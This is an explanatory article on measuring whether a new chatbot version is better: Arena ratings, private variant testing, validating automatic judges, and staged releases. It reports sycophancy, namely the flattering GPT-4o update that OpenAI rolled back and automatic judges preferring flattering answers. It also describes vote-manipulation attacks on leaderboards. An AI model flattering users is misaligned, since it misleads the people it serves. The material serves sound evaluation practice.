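A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to one, which correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A is about 70 points above B and 141 above C. These ratings predict that A would beat C in 69% of votes, although nobody has compared A with C directly.

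That prediction can be wrong. If voters then compare A and C 100 times and split evenly, no set of ratings fits all three results. The best compromise puts A about 23 points above B, which implies a win rate of 53% instead of the 60% it actually won. The rating gap between two versions of one model therefore depends heavily on how each did against other companies' models. A single rating per model also can't represent circular majorities.

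People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. Elo updates a player's rating after each game, so recent games count more. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a rating of this kind keeps adapting, while a rating fitted to all the votes at once settles on the true value if there is one. Fitting all the votes at once makes more sense for a model that doesn't change between votes.

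### An old and a new Claude model with the same score

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the Arena rankings, lists three Anthropic models at 1503 for 16 to 22 November: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 came out that month, and Opus 4.6 in February. Arena's own page for 22 November puts these two one point apart:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) |
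|---|---|---|
| Score on Arena's page | 1,502 (8th) | 1,503 (7th) |
| Score in the weekly summary | 1503 ± 9 (7th) | 1503 ± 3 (8th) |
| Votes | 5,216 | 84,188 |

The two models appear in a different order on different pages, but the difference isn't important. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the range of places a model could occupy given all the models' margins of error. Based on the margins in the weekly summary, either model could rank as high as third.

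Fable 5.2 probably does not have a large lead hidden by a lack of votes. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the gap is √(9² + 3²), or about 9.5 points. Fable 5.2 would then win between 48.6% and 51.4% of direct comparisons. The true range is probably a little wider. A margin of nine points is about what 5,216 completely independent votes would give, so it makes no allowance for people who vote many times.

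The newer models are clearly ahead on difficult tests. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 a score of about 156 on its index of AI capabilities, while its *Models* page gives 163 and 164 to the models Anthropic released in June and September. Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on another index of difficult tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It also leads by 107 points on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on sessions where models do programming work.

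"Max" and "High" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it responds, so the comparison is between a new model at its highest setting and an old one at a lower setting. The higher setting should help Fable 5.2, unless voters dislike waiting. But more effort doesn't seem to matter much on the Text board. Opus 4.6 at High is only seven points above the entry for Opus 4.6 with no effort label, and the gap for Opus 4.7 is the same.

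**Ordinary prompts may no longer show which model is better.** If someone asks for a birthday message, both models can write a good one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that only 5.5% of prompts are expert-level. Suppose the newer model wins 70% of the comparisons on those and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate would be 0.055 × 70 + 0.945 × 50 = 51.1%, a lead of about eight rating points, which is within the margin of error for Fable 5.2. Voters may also fail to notice which of two answers to an expert-level prompt is right.

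In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view from using the models and reading other people's reports. He expects Fable 5.2 to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks.

Votes on larger tasks support this explanation. On Arena's separate board for web pages that models build, Fable 5.2 is first with 1824 points. Opus 4.6 is not in the top ten, and the tenth model has 1743 points. If Opus 4.6 is still on that board, Fable 5.2 would beat it at least 61% of the time. The difficulty of the subject alone seems to matter less. When Arena (2026) counts only Text prompts about software, Opus 4.6 is seventh, ahead of the newer Opus 5.5. Answering a question about code in a chat window is often much easier than building something.

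**Voters may reward style.** They might like the manner of Anthropic's older model enough to make up for weaker reasoning. The Text scores already adjust for length and some formatting, so the preference would have to come from other qualities, such as warmth, humour or flattery.

**Users may want something that hard tests don't measure.** One model can solve more physics problems than another and still be worse at understanding what an upset person needs. OpenAI has the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index, at 166, but no model in the top 15 on Arena's Text board. That gap could reflect style or real differences in helpfulness, and the votes can't show which because they don't include reasons.

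The first explanation has the best support because it accounts for both the tie on everyday prompts and the wide gap on larger tasks, but the evidence doesn't exclude the others. A developer could test them by selecting a few hundred everyday prompts and asking raters for their reasons, then showing other raters the same answers rewritten in one neutral style. If the older model's votes disappear after the rewriting, style was probably responsible; otherwise, its content was probably better for those prompts.

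### Adjusting for length and formatting

Style control adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, with only response length included,

log(odds that A wins) = k × (R_A − R_B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

where k converts rating points to log-odds and b is the effect of extra length. The computer estimates the ratings and b together. It can separate them because the same model writes long responses to some prompts and short ones to others. If A usually wins 60% of comparisons with B when its response is longer, but only 50% when the two lengths match, some of A's success goes to the length term instead of its rating. Headings, bold text and lists can each have a similar term.

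Suppose a candidate wins 57% of its comparisons with the old version, which is a lead of 49 points. Its responses are always longer than the old version's, and votes on other models suggest that the extra length is worth 30 points. Subtracting these leaves a lead of 19 points, so the candidate would be expected to win 52.7% of comparisons if both versions wrote responses of equal length.

This calculation assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, prompt and voter, but voters may like a longer travel plan and find a longer greeting annoying. It also assumes that length doesn't contribute to quality. If the candidate's letters are longer because they include the payment date that the old version leaves out, the adjustment will remove credit for a real improvement. The adjustment also can't correct for qualities that nobody has measured, so a model that flatters people in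 short, plain paragraphs keeps the full advantage it gets from flattery.

A developer should therefore look at both results. The unadjusted win rate is closer to what users will experience, because they will get the long responses. The adjusted rate helps show why the candidate won.

Arena uses the same method to correct other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons of two. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias. These terms remove the average bias, but they depend on the same assumption, that the size of the bias can be estimated separately from the models' quality.

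### Private tests and unequal data

A company can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, its family of open models. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality.

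A score based on 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires, has a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of 11. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the best score will be about 22 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place on the November board.

Fresh votes after release remove this luck, but testing many variants still helps the company find the one that Arena's visitors like most. If visitors like jokes, a variant that writes them will have a truly higher Arena score than one that doesn't, though the company's own customers may prefer the one without jokes.

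Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. The data includes real prompts and people's choices, which developers can use for training. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena. An automatic judge scored those responses, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and also has models on Arena.

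Arena replied that a company choosing to submit more tests than its rivals doesn't make the system unfair. This answers the complaint about access, but not the statistical problem of publishing the best of many scores. Under the new rules that LMArena (2025) published in May, a company that tested more than ten models in parallel before a release received only a "provisional" score until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models, and all the vote data behind its ranking from July.

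Since September 2025, Arena has labelled any score from anonymous testing "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. This rule is better than the earlier one, because luck can affect the best of three variants too. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants. At least 20% of comparisons must involve only public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena now promises to release "a fraction of the data" and no longer commits to publishing every vote behind the ranking.

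### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Arena, but it released a different version to the public. Arena responded that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, so readers could see the long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled responses that had won the votes. It then tested the public version, which came 32nd.

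The votes for the customised version were probably sincere, but they applied to a model that nobody could download. Arena now requires companies that offer early access to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the score if it isn't. The same precaution is useful in a private test, because if someone edits the system prompt after the raters have finished, the win rate applies only to the old prompt.

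The episode is also some evidence that style affects votes, since the two versions had the same name and similar origins but very different rankings. It can't show how much each element of style contributed, because Meta changed the model as a whole.

### Fake and careless votes

A determined cheat can recognise a model even when its name is hidden. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 95% accuracy in identifying which model wrote a response. An attacker can then vote for a chosen model whenever it appears. In a simulation based on past votes, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences.

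New models' ratings are much easier to manipulate because they have fewer votes. If a model has won half of its 5,216 votes against equally strong opponents, adding 500 fake wins raises its win rate to 54.4% and its rating by about 30 points. The same 500 wins raise the rating of a model with 84,188 votes by only two points. This calculation leaves out Arena's filters, which would catch some of the fake votes.

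Careless votes can distort a ranking even when no one is dishonest. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of the votes were careless or malicious. Five places can be a small change in quality, though. In November 2026, only three points separated sixth place from tenth.

Arena limits how many votes can come from one internet address each day and uses tools to detect bots. Since July 2025 it has also excluded conversations where the visitor tried to find out a model's name, which affected less than 4% of votes, and thinned out very common prompts, which removed about 10%. In September 2025 it began excluding people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This filter can catch people who click at random, but a patient attacker could evade it by voting normally most of the time. The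 number of remaining fake votes is hard to know because undetected ones look like real votes.

### Who pays for the ranking

Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, so some of its customers may have models in its public ranking. The paid evaluations use the same community of voters as the ranking. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, a note for investors, describes each free vote as raw material for the paid business.

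Arena could favour a paying customer. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that it has a strong reason not to, because companies pay for a ranking that people trust, and suspicion of favouritism would make the product less valuable. The argument is reasonable, but the incentive works only if outsiders would notice favouritism. Arena has published its ranking code, so anyone can check the calculation. But outsiders would need the complete data to check how Arena chose the comparisons and filtered the votes, and Arena publishes only part of it.

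Paying customers could also gain an advantage even if the ranking doesn't favour them. A customer that buys more evaluations learns more about what Arena's visitors like and can use this to improve its next model. A smaller developer with an equally good model may never get that information. Scores would be easier to interpret if it were public how many private tests each company had run before a release and whether it had paid for them.

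### What a developer can learn about one version

Arena is an inefficient way to compare two versions of one model, because it mostly pits each version against other companies' models. Detecting a true win rate of 51%, a gap of about seven rating points, takes 19,600 independent votes if people compare the versions directly. If each version instead faces opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already known, the errors in both scores add up, so each version needs about 39,200 votes. The total is then about 78,400, four times as many as in the direct comparison.

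A developer can still check whether the candidate is much worse than the old version for general chat. If the pass criterion allows a win rate as low as 45%, the candidate can score up to 35 points below the old version. Suppose the candidate scores 1,490 ± 9 and the old version 1,500 ± 3. The gap is 10 ± 9.5 points, so the candidate's expected win rate is between about 47% and 50%. The candidate would pass on Arena's prompts with Arena's voters.

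Those voters may be very different from the developer's users. The makers of the tenants' assistant would learn almost nothing about eviction letters from people who ask Arena for recipes and code. Arena's boards for subjects such as law are more relevant, but they have fewer votes and therefore wider margins of error.

Developers should be especially cautious with early scores. Fable 5.2 fell from 1838 to 1824 on the web page board in its second week, as its votes rose from 1,215 to 2,042, but the change was within its margin of error. Developers should wait for votes on the exact version that users will get, compare the gap between two scores with their combined margin of error, and ignore the rank.

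A developer will often find it more useful to hold the same kind of anonymous vote among its own users than to rely on the public ranking. The users vote on their own prompts, and every comparison is between the old version and the candidate. This directly measures the candidate's win rate among those users, and the developer can ask some of them further questions, which a public score doesn't allow.

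## Checking automatic judges against human raters

A language model used as an automatic judge can compare thousands of pairs of responses overnight, for much less money than paid raters. Collecting votes from users takes longer, even when they are willing. Many developers therefore have a judge rate most of the responses and pay people to rate a sample. They can use the human ratings to check how far to trust the judge and to correct its result.

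### A procedure with a threshold

For the tenants' assistant, the tester could draw 100 pairs of letters at random and have at least three people compare each pair. The tester would then give the judge the same pairs and the same question, and compare its answers with the majority's and with each person's.

The judge's agreement with the majority needs to be compared with a typical rater's. Suppose the judge chooses the same letter as the majority on 75% of the items. If a typical rater matches the majority of the other raters 73% of the time, the judge is about as good as another rater, but if a typical rater matches them 92% of the time, the judge is much worse.

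*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test that a judge can pass or fail. The tester leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters. The judge beats the rater if it does at least as well, with a small allowance for its lower cost and a statistical test to rule out luck. The tester repeats this for every rater and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them. The method needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

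Crowd workers often rate only a few items each, which makes it hard to compare the judge with any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing panels. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, it allows disagreement (one minus alpha) to rise by up to 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panel's alpha has to be reliably above 0.34.

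Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 collections of human ratings. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. This rose to 95 when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, although a judge with several attempts is also more likely to pass by chance. Every judge passed on one collection and none passed on several others, so a judge needs a separate check for each task.

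The test is least useful when people barely agree. Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, a judge that answers at random starts to pass once the human alpha falls below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold. Comparisons of two similar versions may also fall below it.

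**Rechecking the judge.** A check on the old version's responses may not apply to the candidate's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with

J = share of correct responses accepted + share of wrong responses rejected − 1

which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's.

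A judge whose error rates differ between versions can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 70% of the old version's letters are legally correct and 75% of the candidate's are. The judge accepts 90% of the old version's correct letters but only 80% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate's friendlier style leads to more errors. It also accepts 20% of the wrong letters from each. It therefore accepts 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 69% of the old version's letters and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the candidate's.

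*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's error rates on human-labelled responses:

true share correct = (share accepted + share of wrong responses rejected − 1) ÷ J

If the tester measures the error rates only on the old version, J is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The corrected figures are then 70% for the old version and 64% for the candidate, so the candidate appears worse even though it is better. Measuring the candidate's error rates separately gives its correct figure of 75%. Fiedler found a real reversal like this in the biology test, where a shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence.

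The tester should therefore collect new human ratings for every candidate, and also whenever the judge's model, prompt or settings change.

### How disagreement flatters a judge

An overall agreement figure can make a judge look as good as a person when it is not. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge with five people who had labelled how pairs of sentences were related. Overall, the people had an alpha of 0.70 with one another, and the judge had an alpha of 0.72 with their majority label. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge's alpha with them was only 0.83. Its overall figure matched theirs because its alpha with the majority was 0.37 on the most disputed items, where the people's alpha with one another was 0.04.

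Random answers can seem to match human raters well on disputed items. If two raters disagree about a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will always match one of them.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three collections of ratings from software engineering: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. They took the best automatic judge from each original study and grouped the items by how closely people agreed. They also added a fairer human baseline, which compares each person with the median of the other raters. A median smooths out individual errors, so a judge scored against it has an advantage over people scored against one another.

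The table shows alpha for GPT-4's scores of how well the 400 descriptions explained the reason for a change:

| Descriptions | Judge and the human median | People with one another | One person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six people agreed (85) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores one point apart (115) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Scores further apart (200) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

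On the contested descriptions in the last row, GPT-4 scores 0.63, which is 0.06 above the fairer baseline of 0.57, a difference that chance could explain. Its lead looks much larger against the score of 0.40 for people.

The comparison also favors the judge because of how the contested descriptions were chosen. A description counts as contested when these six raters disagreed about it, which guarantees them a low score, while the judge's answers played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues used three of the raters to pick the contested descriptions and the other three as the baseline, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small but significant advantage of 0.07 when compared with individual raters.

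On the contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 when judging whether the summaries covered the important content. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed about it. The human rater led by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. Both leads were larger than GPT-4-turbo's on the same summaries, so this method would make an ordinary rater look superhuman.

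Grouping items using the held-out person's own score also exaggerates human agreement on the easy items, where it guarantees a score of 1.00. When the researchers grouped the descriptions without that score, the person's agreement on the easiest group fell from 1.00 to 0.76. GPT-4 still did significantly worse. Over all items, the judges scored below the fairer human baseline in all nine comparisons, significantly so in seven.

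Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were no better overall than the older judges. On the reasons for code changes, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with GPT-4's 0.75. The comparison favoured GPT-4, because the original study had chosen it and its prompt as the best combination for these descriptions, and the newer models had to use the same prompt. Stronger models have come out since. The result suggests that a newer model won't necessarily judge better, though it doesn't show that new models are poor judges.

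He and colleagues recommend leaving contested items to human raters. A tester doesn't know which unrated items are contested, but the sample of human ratings can show which kinds of prompt tend to divide raters. If people disagree about the tone of eviction letters but agree about requests for repairs, more of the human ratings should go to the eviction letters.

### Items with several acceptable answers

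A single rater can also find more than one answer acceptable. For example, a rater who is asked whether a letter is threatening may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, because the question doesn't define a threat. If the form allows only one answer, the results won't show that the rater found both acceptable.

Suppose 100 raters are asked whether a letter is threatening, and 50 would accept only "no", 20 would accept only "yes", and 30 would accept either. If those 30 all choose "no" when forced to pick one, the result is 80 to 20. An automatic judge with the same 50–20–30 split that outputs "yes" when either answer is acceptable will split 50 to 50 over repeated runs, and will seem to disagree with the raters. The 80–20 result could also come from raters who would each accept only one answer. The difference matters to a company that wants to block any letter that could reasonably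 seem threatening, because half of the raters would accept "yes" in the first case and only a fifth in the second.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how items with more than one acceptable answer affect the choice of judge. They had eight models perform 11 rating tasks, once by choosing a single answer and once by marking every acceptable one. The models differed widely in which answer they chose when they would have accepted more than one. For example, when a model had rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

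The method changed which judge ranked first. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared single answers. When they compared all acceptable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

However, the human raters had been asked for only one answer each time, so the researchers calculated which others they might have accepted, under a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The study therefore shows that the ranking can change, but not that Mistral Small was the best judge. If people seldom see two acceptable answers, the best of the usual methods works nearly as well for choosing a judge.

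The simplest remedy is to define an option for doubtful cases, such as "maybe" or, in a pairwise comparison, a tie. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every acceptable answer. If the tester has already collected single answers, it may be enough to ask raters for both their single answer and every acceptable answer on about 100 items. In their simulations, a sample of that size worked almost as well as full data.

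### Consistency is not accuracy

An automatic judge can give different verdicts on the same item, so the tester should run it several times. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical settings. One task was to choose between two chatbots' conversations or call a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Two of its runs therefore matched at most 74% of the time on average, not much better than the 68% for people who judged the same responses again after three days.

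Taking the majority of the three runs helped a little. On a different task, detecting factual errors in summaries, it raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69.8% to 72.3%. The researchers also report that turning off randomness hurt accuracy, but the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. A judge without randomness repeats its answers, including its mistakes, so it is safer to conclude that turning off randomness doesn't improve accuracy.

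Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average of nine people's scores:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

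The more consistent of the two judges gave scores further from those of the human raters. Both judges are small and dated, and the responses came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that often writes nonsense. The human raters agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, so differences in human taste don't explain the gap between their scores and the judges'. Stronger judges would probably do better, but the test would still have to measure consistency and accuracy separately.

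### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic ratings with a few human ones. The tester has the judge rate every item and people rate a random sample, and then calculates

corrected win rate = people's result on the sample + λ × (judge's result on all items − judge's result on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts human votes. If it doesn't predict them at all, λ is zero and only the human votes count.

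Suppose the judge compares 2,000 pairs of letters and prefers the candidate's letter in 60% of them. People rate a random 200 of the pairs. In those 200, the candidate wins 61% according to the judge but 54% according to people. If λ is 0.63, the corrected win rate is 54 + 0.63 × (60 − 61) = 53.4%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge adds:

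equivalent human ratings = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

Here n is the number of items that people rated, N is the total number of items, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings. If ρ² is 0.4, the 200 human ratings are equivalent to 200 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 312.

| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 ratings | 60% | 57.9% to 62.1% |
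| People alone, 200 ratings | 54% | 47.1% to 60.9% |
| Both, with the correction | 53.4% | 47.9% to 58.9% |

The judge's ratings alone give a narrow interval around the wrong win rate. The corrected interval is only a little narrower than the one from human ratings alone, and it still includes 50%. The main benefit is that the company needs fewer human ratings. If the judge rated 10,000 items, the company could detect a true win rate of 55% with about 490 human ratings instead of 784.

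Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Automatic judges of human preferences may fall short of both figures. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's labels matched human votes from Arena 68.34% of the time. If the votes were evenly divided, that would be a correlation of about 0.37 and a ρ² of 0.13, so 200 human ratings combined with the model's labels would be about as precise as 228 human ratings alone.

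Disagreement among raters limits how well even a perfect judge can match individual votes. If each rater has a 20% chance of choosing against the majority, a judge that always predicts the majority will match only 80% of individual votes. If the votes are evenly divided overall, its ρ² will be 0.36. Averaging several ratings of each sampled item would raise ρ² but cost more.

The correction has several conditions:

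- **The sample is random.** If people rate only the letters that the judge found difficult, the tester will apply its error on hard letters to all the easy ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume that earlier votes don't influence which items people rate next.
- **The sample is new to the judge.** A tester who adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with these 200 ratings will underestimate its error. The adjustments need a separate set of items.
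- **The sample is large enough.** Arawjo advises at least 30 human ratings per condition, and his software refuses to calculate a correction with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the method to work, and a release decision usually needs many more.
- **The interval allows for differences between raters.** The formula treats the human ratings as independent, so a test with few raters needs a wider interval.

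The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a rating scale, uncorrected judges produced the most false wins when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an otherwise precise judge has little random variation to hide a small bias. If two versions are equally good but the judge picks one of them 52% of the time, 20,000 automatic ratings will almost certainly show a statistically significant win for that version.

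### Whether strong models judge better than people

Some evidence suggests that a strong model is now a better judge than another human rater. In 49 of the 71 cases where a judge passed Omar and colleagues' test with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the judge made the panel agree more. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompting method. In a Google study, *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), an automatic system scored people's teamwork in conversations against a rubric and agreed with two experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, the system had learned from human ratings how to turn its judgements into final scores, so its scoring standard still came from people.

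The claim is most convincing when there is a right answer. One of Omar and colleagues' collections consisted of questions with known answers about what was in a picture. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A model that is accurate about housing law could likewise find wrong deadlines that most tenants would miss.

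A test of which letter tenants would rather send is meant to measure the tenants' own preferences. A judge can only predict those preferences, and even if it predicts individual votes well, it can still get the win rate wrong. Suppose that 58% of tenants prefer the candidate's letter for every prompt. A judge that always picks the candidate will match a randomly chosen tenant 58% of the time, while another tenant would match only 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). The judge predicts votes better than the other tenant does, but its picks give a win rate of 100% instead of 58%.

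Training judges to predict how votes will divide reduces this problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tested such judges on 900 prompts with responses from two versions of Google's Gemma model, and their estimated win rates were closer to the human result. But a judge can learn the division only from people's votes, which may not reflect what a new group of users wants. Judges' preferences also differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, judges chose flattering responses far more often than people did, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they missed what users wanted.

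People's answers can be unreliable too, because raters change their minds and can miss a mistake when the tone is confident. A judge can help by catching an error, such as a letter that asks for £50 too much. The tester can then show tenants the error and ask again which letter they would send. If they still prefer the friendlier letter once the amount is corrected, a judge that prefers the other letter has predicted their preference wrongly, however good its reasons are.

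## Deciding whether to release the new version

A candidate version may have a good win rate with human raters and a different one with an automatic judge, while a colleague of the tester dislikes it for reasons she can't quite explain. The company then has to decide whether to release it. It can decide in stages, giving the candidate to a few people before giving it to everyone.

### From offline tests to rollback

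In its account of the 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI lists four kinds of check before a launch: offline tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. The developer can then release the new version in steps to a growing share of users.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
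|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Benchmarks, raters and automatic judges assess stored responses | Changes in qualities the tester chose to measure | Qualities nobody thought of |
| Expert hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the candidate at length | Odd habits and changes of manner | Rare failures |
| Safety tests | Testers try to provoke dangerous responses | Known kinds of severe failure | Harm that looks like ordinary helpfulness |
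| A/B test | A small random group uses the candidate | Changes in clicks, choices and amount of use | Harm that users don't notice |
| Gradual release | More users get the candidate at each step | Rare failures | Effects that take months |

An A/B test measures how people react when they use the candidate for their own purposes, which a panel of raters doesn't measure. The company should assign each user to one version for the whole test, because someone who gets warm responses in the morning and curt ones in the afternoon may react to the change rather than to either version.

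Most users never click on a rating button, so the test has to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of responses that get a thumbs-down under the two versions, 80% power requires this many responses from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 responses from each version, and more if the same users contribute many of them.

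A gradual release can expose failures that are too rare for the earlier stages. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations. A test with 3,000 prompts has a 3% chance of producing the failure. If the assistant has ten million conversations a day, a release to 1% of users will produce about one failure a day, although someone still has to notice it.

The first users can also be the company's own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. Some early groups are less typical of later users. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to businesses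 first so that they could address vulnerabilities. The businesses' experience would be a poor guide to how people at home would like the model's tone.

Rollback means returning users to the old version. It limits how long users are exposed to a bad version but can't undo what they have already done on bad advice. To roll back quickly, the company has to keep the old version ready to run. It should also decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, so that nobody has to argue about it while complaints are arriving.

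### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update went through offline tests, expert testing and an A/B test, and OpenAI still had to withdraw it. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, stored memories and newer data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) is more suspicious of the thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and he suspects those clicks reward responses that merely please.

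The offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers, however, felt that it was "slightly off". Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the testers did not name it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The release process had no test for flattery.

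OpenAI had favorable measurements of the update but also a vague feeling that something was wrong with it. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Giving the update to 1% of them for the first week would have limited it to about five million people. But the company had seen no cause for alarm in the A/B test, which was also small, so a slower release would have helped only if someone had been reading conversations or complaints.

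Afterwards OpenAI changed its rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if nobody can measure them perfectly and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to test for flattery before each release. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

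### A good measurement of the wrong thing

OpenAI needed to know whether the responses were good for people, and someone who has just been praised is badly placed to judge that. Nothing suggests that OpenAI counted users' approval incorrectly, but it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

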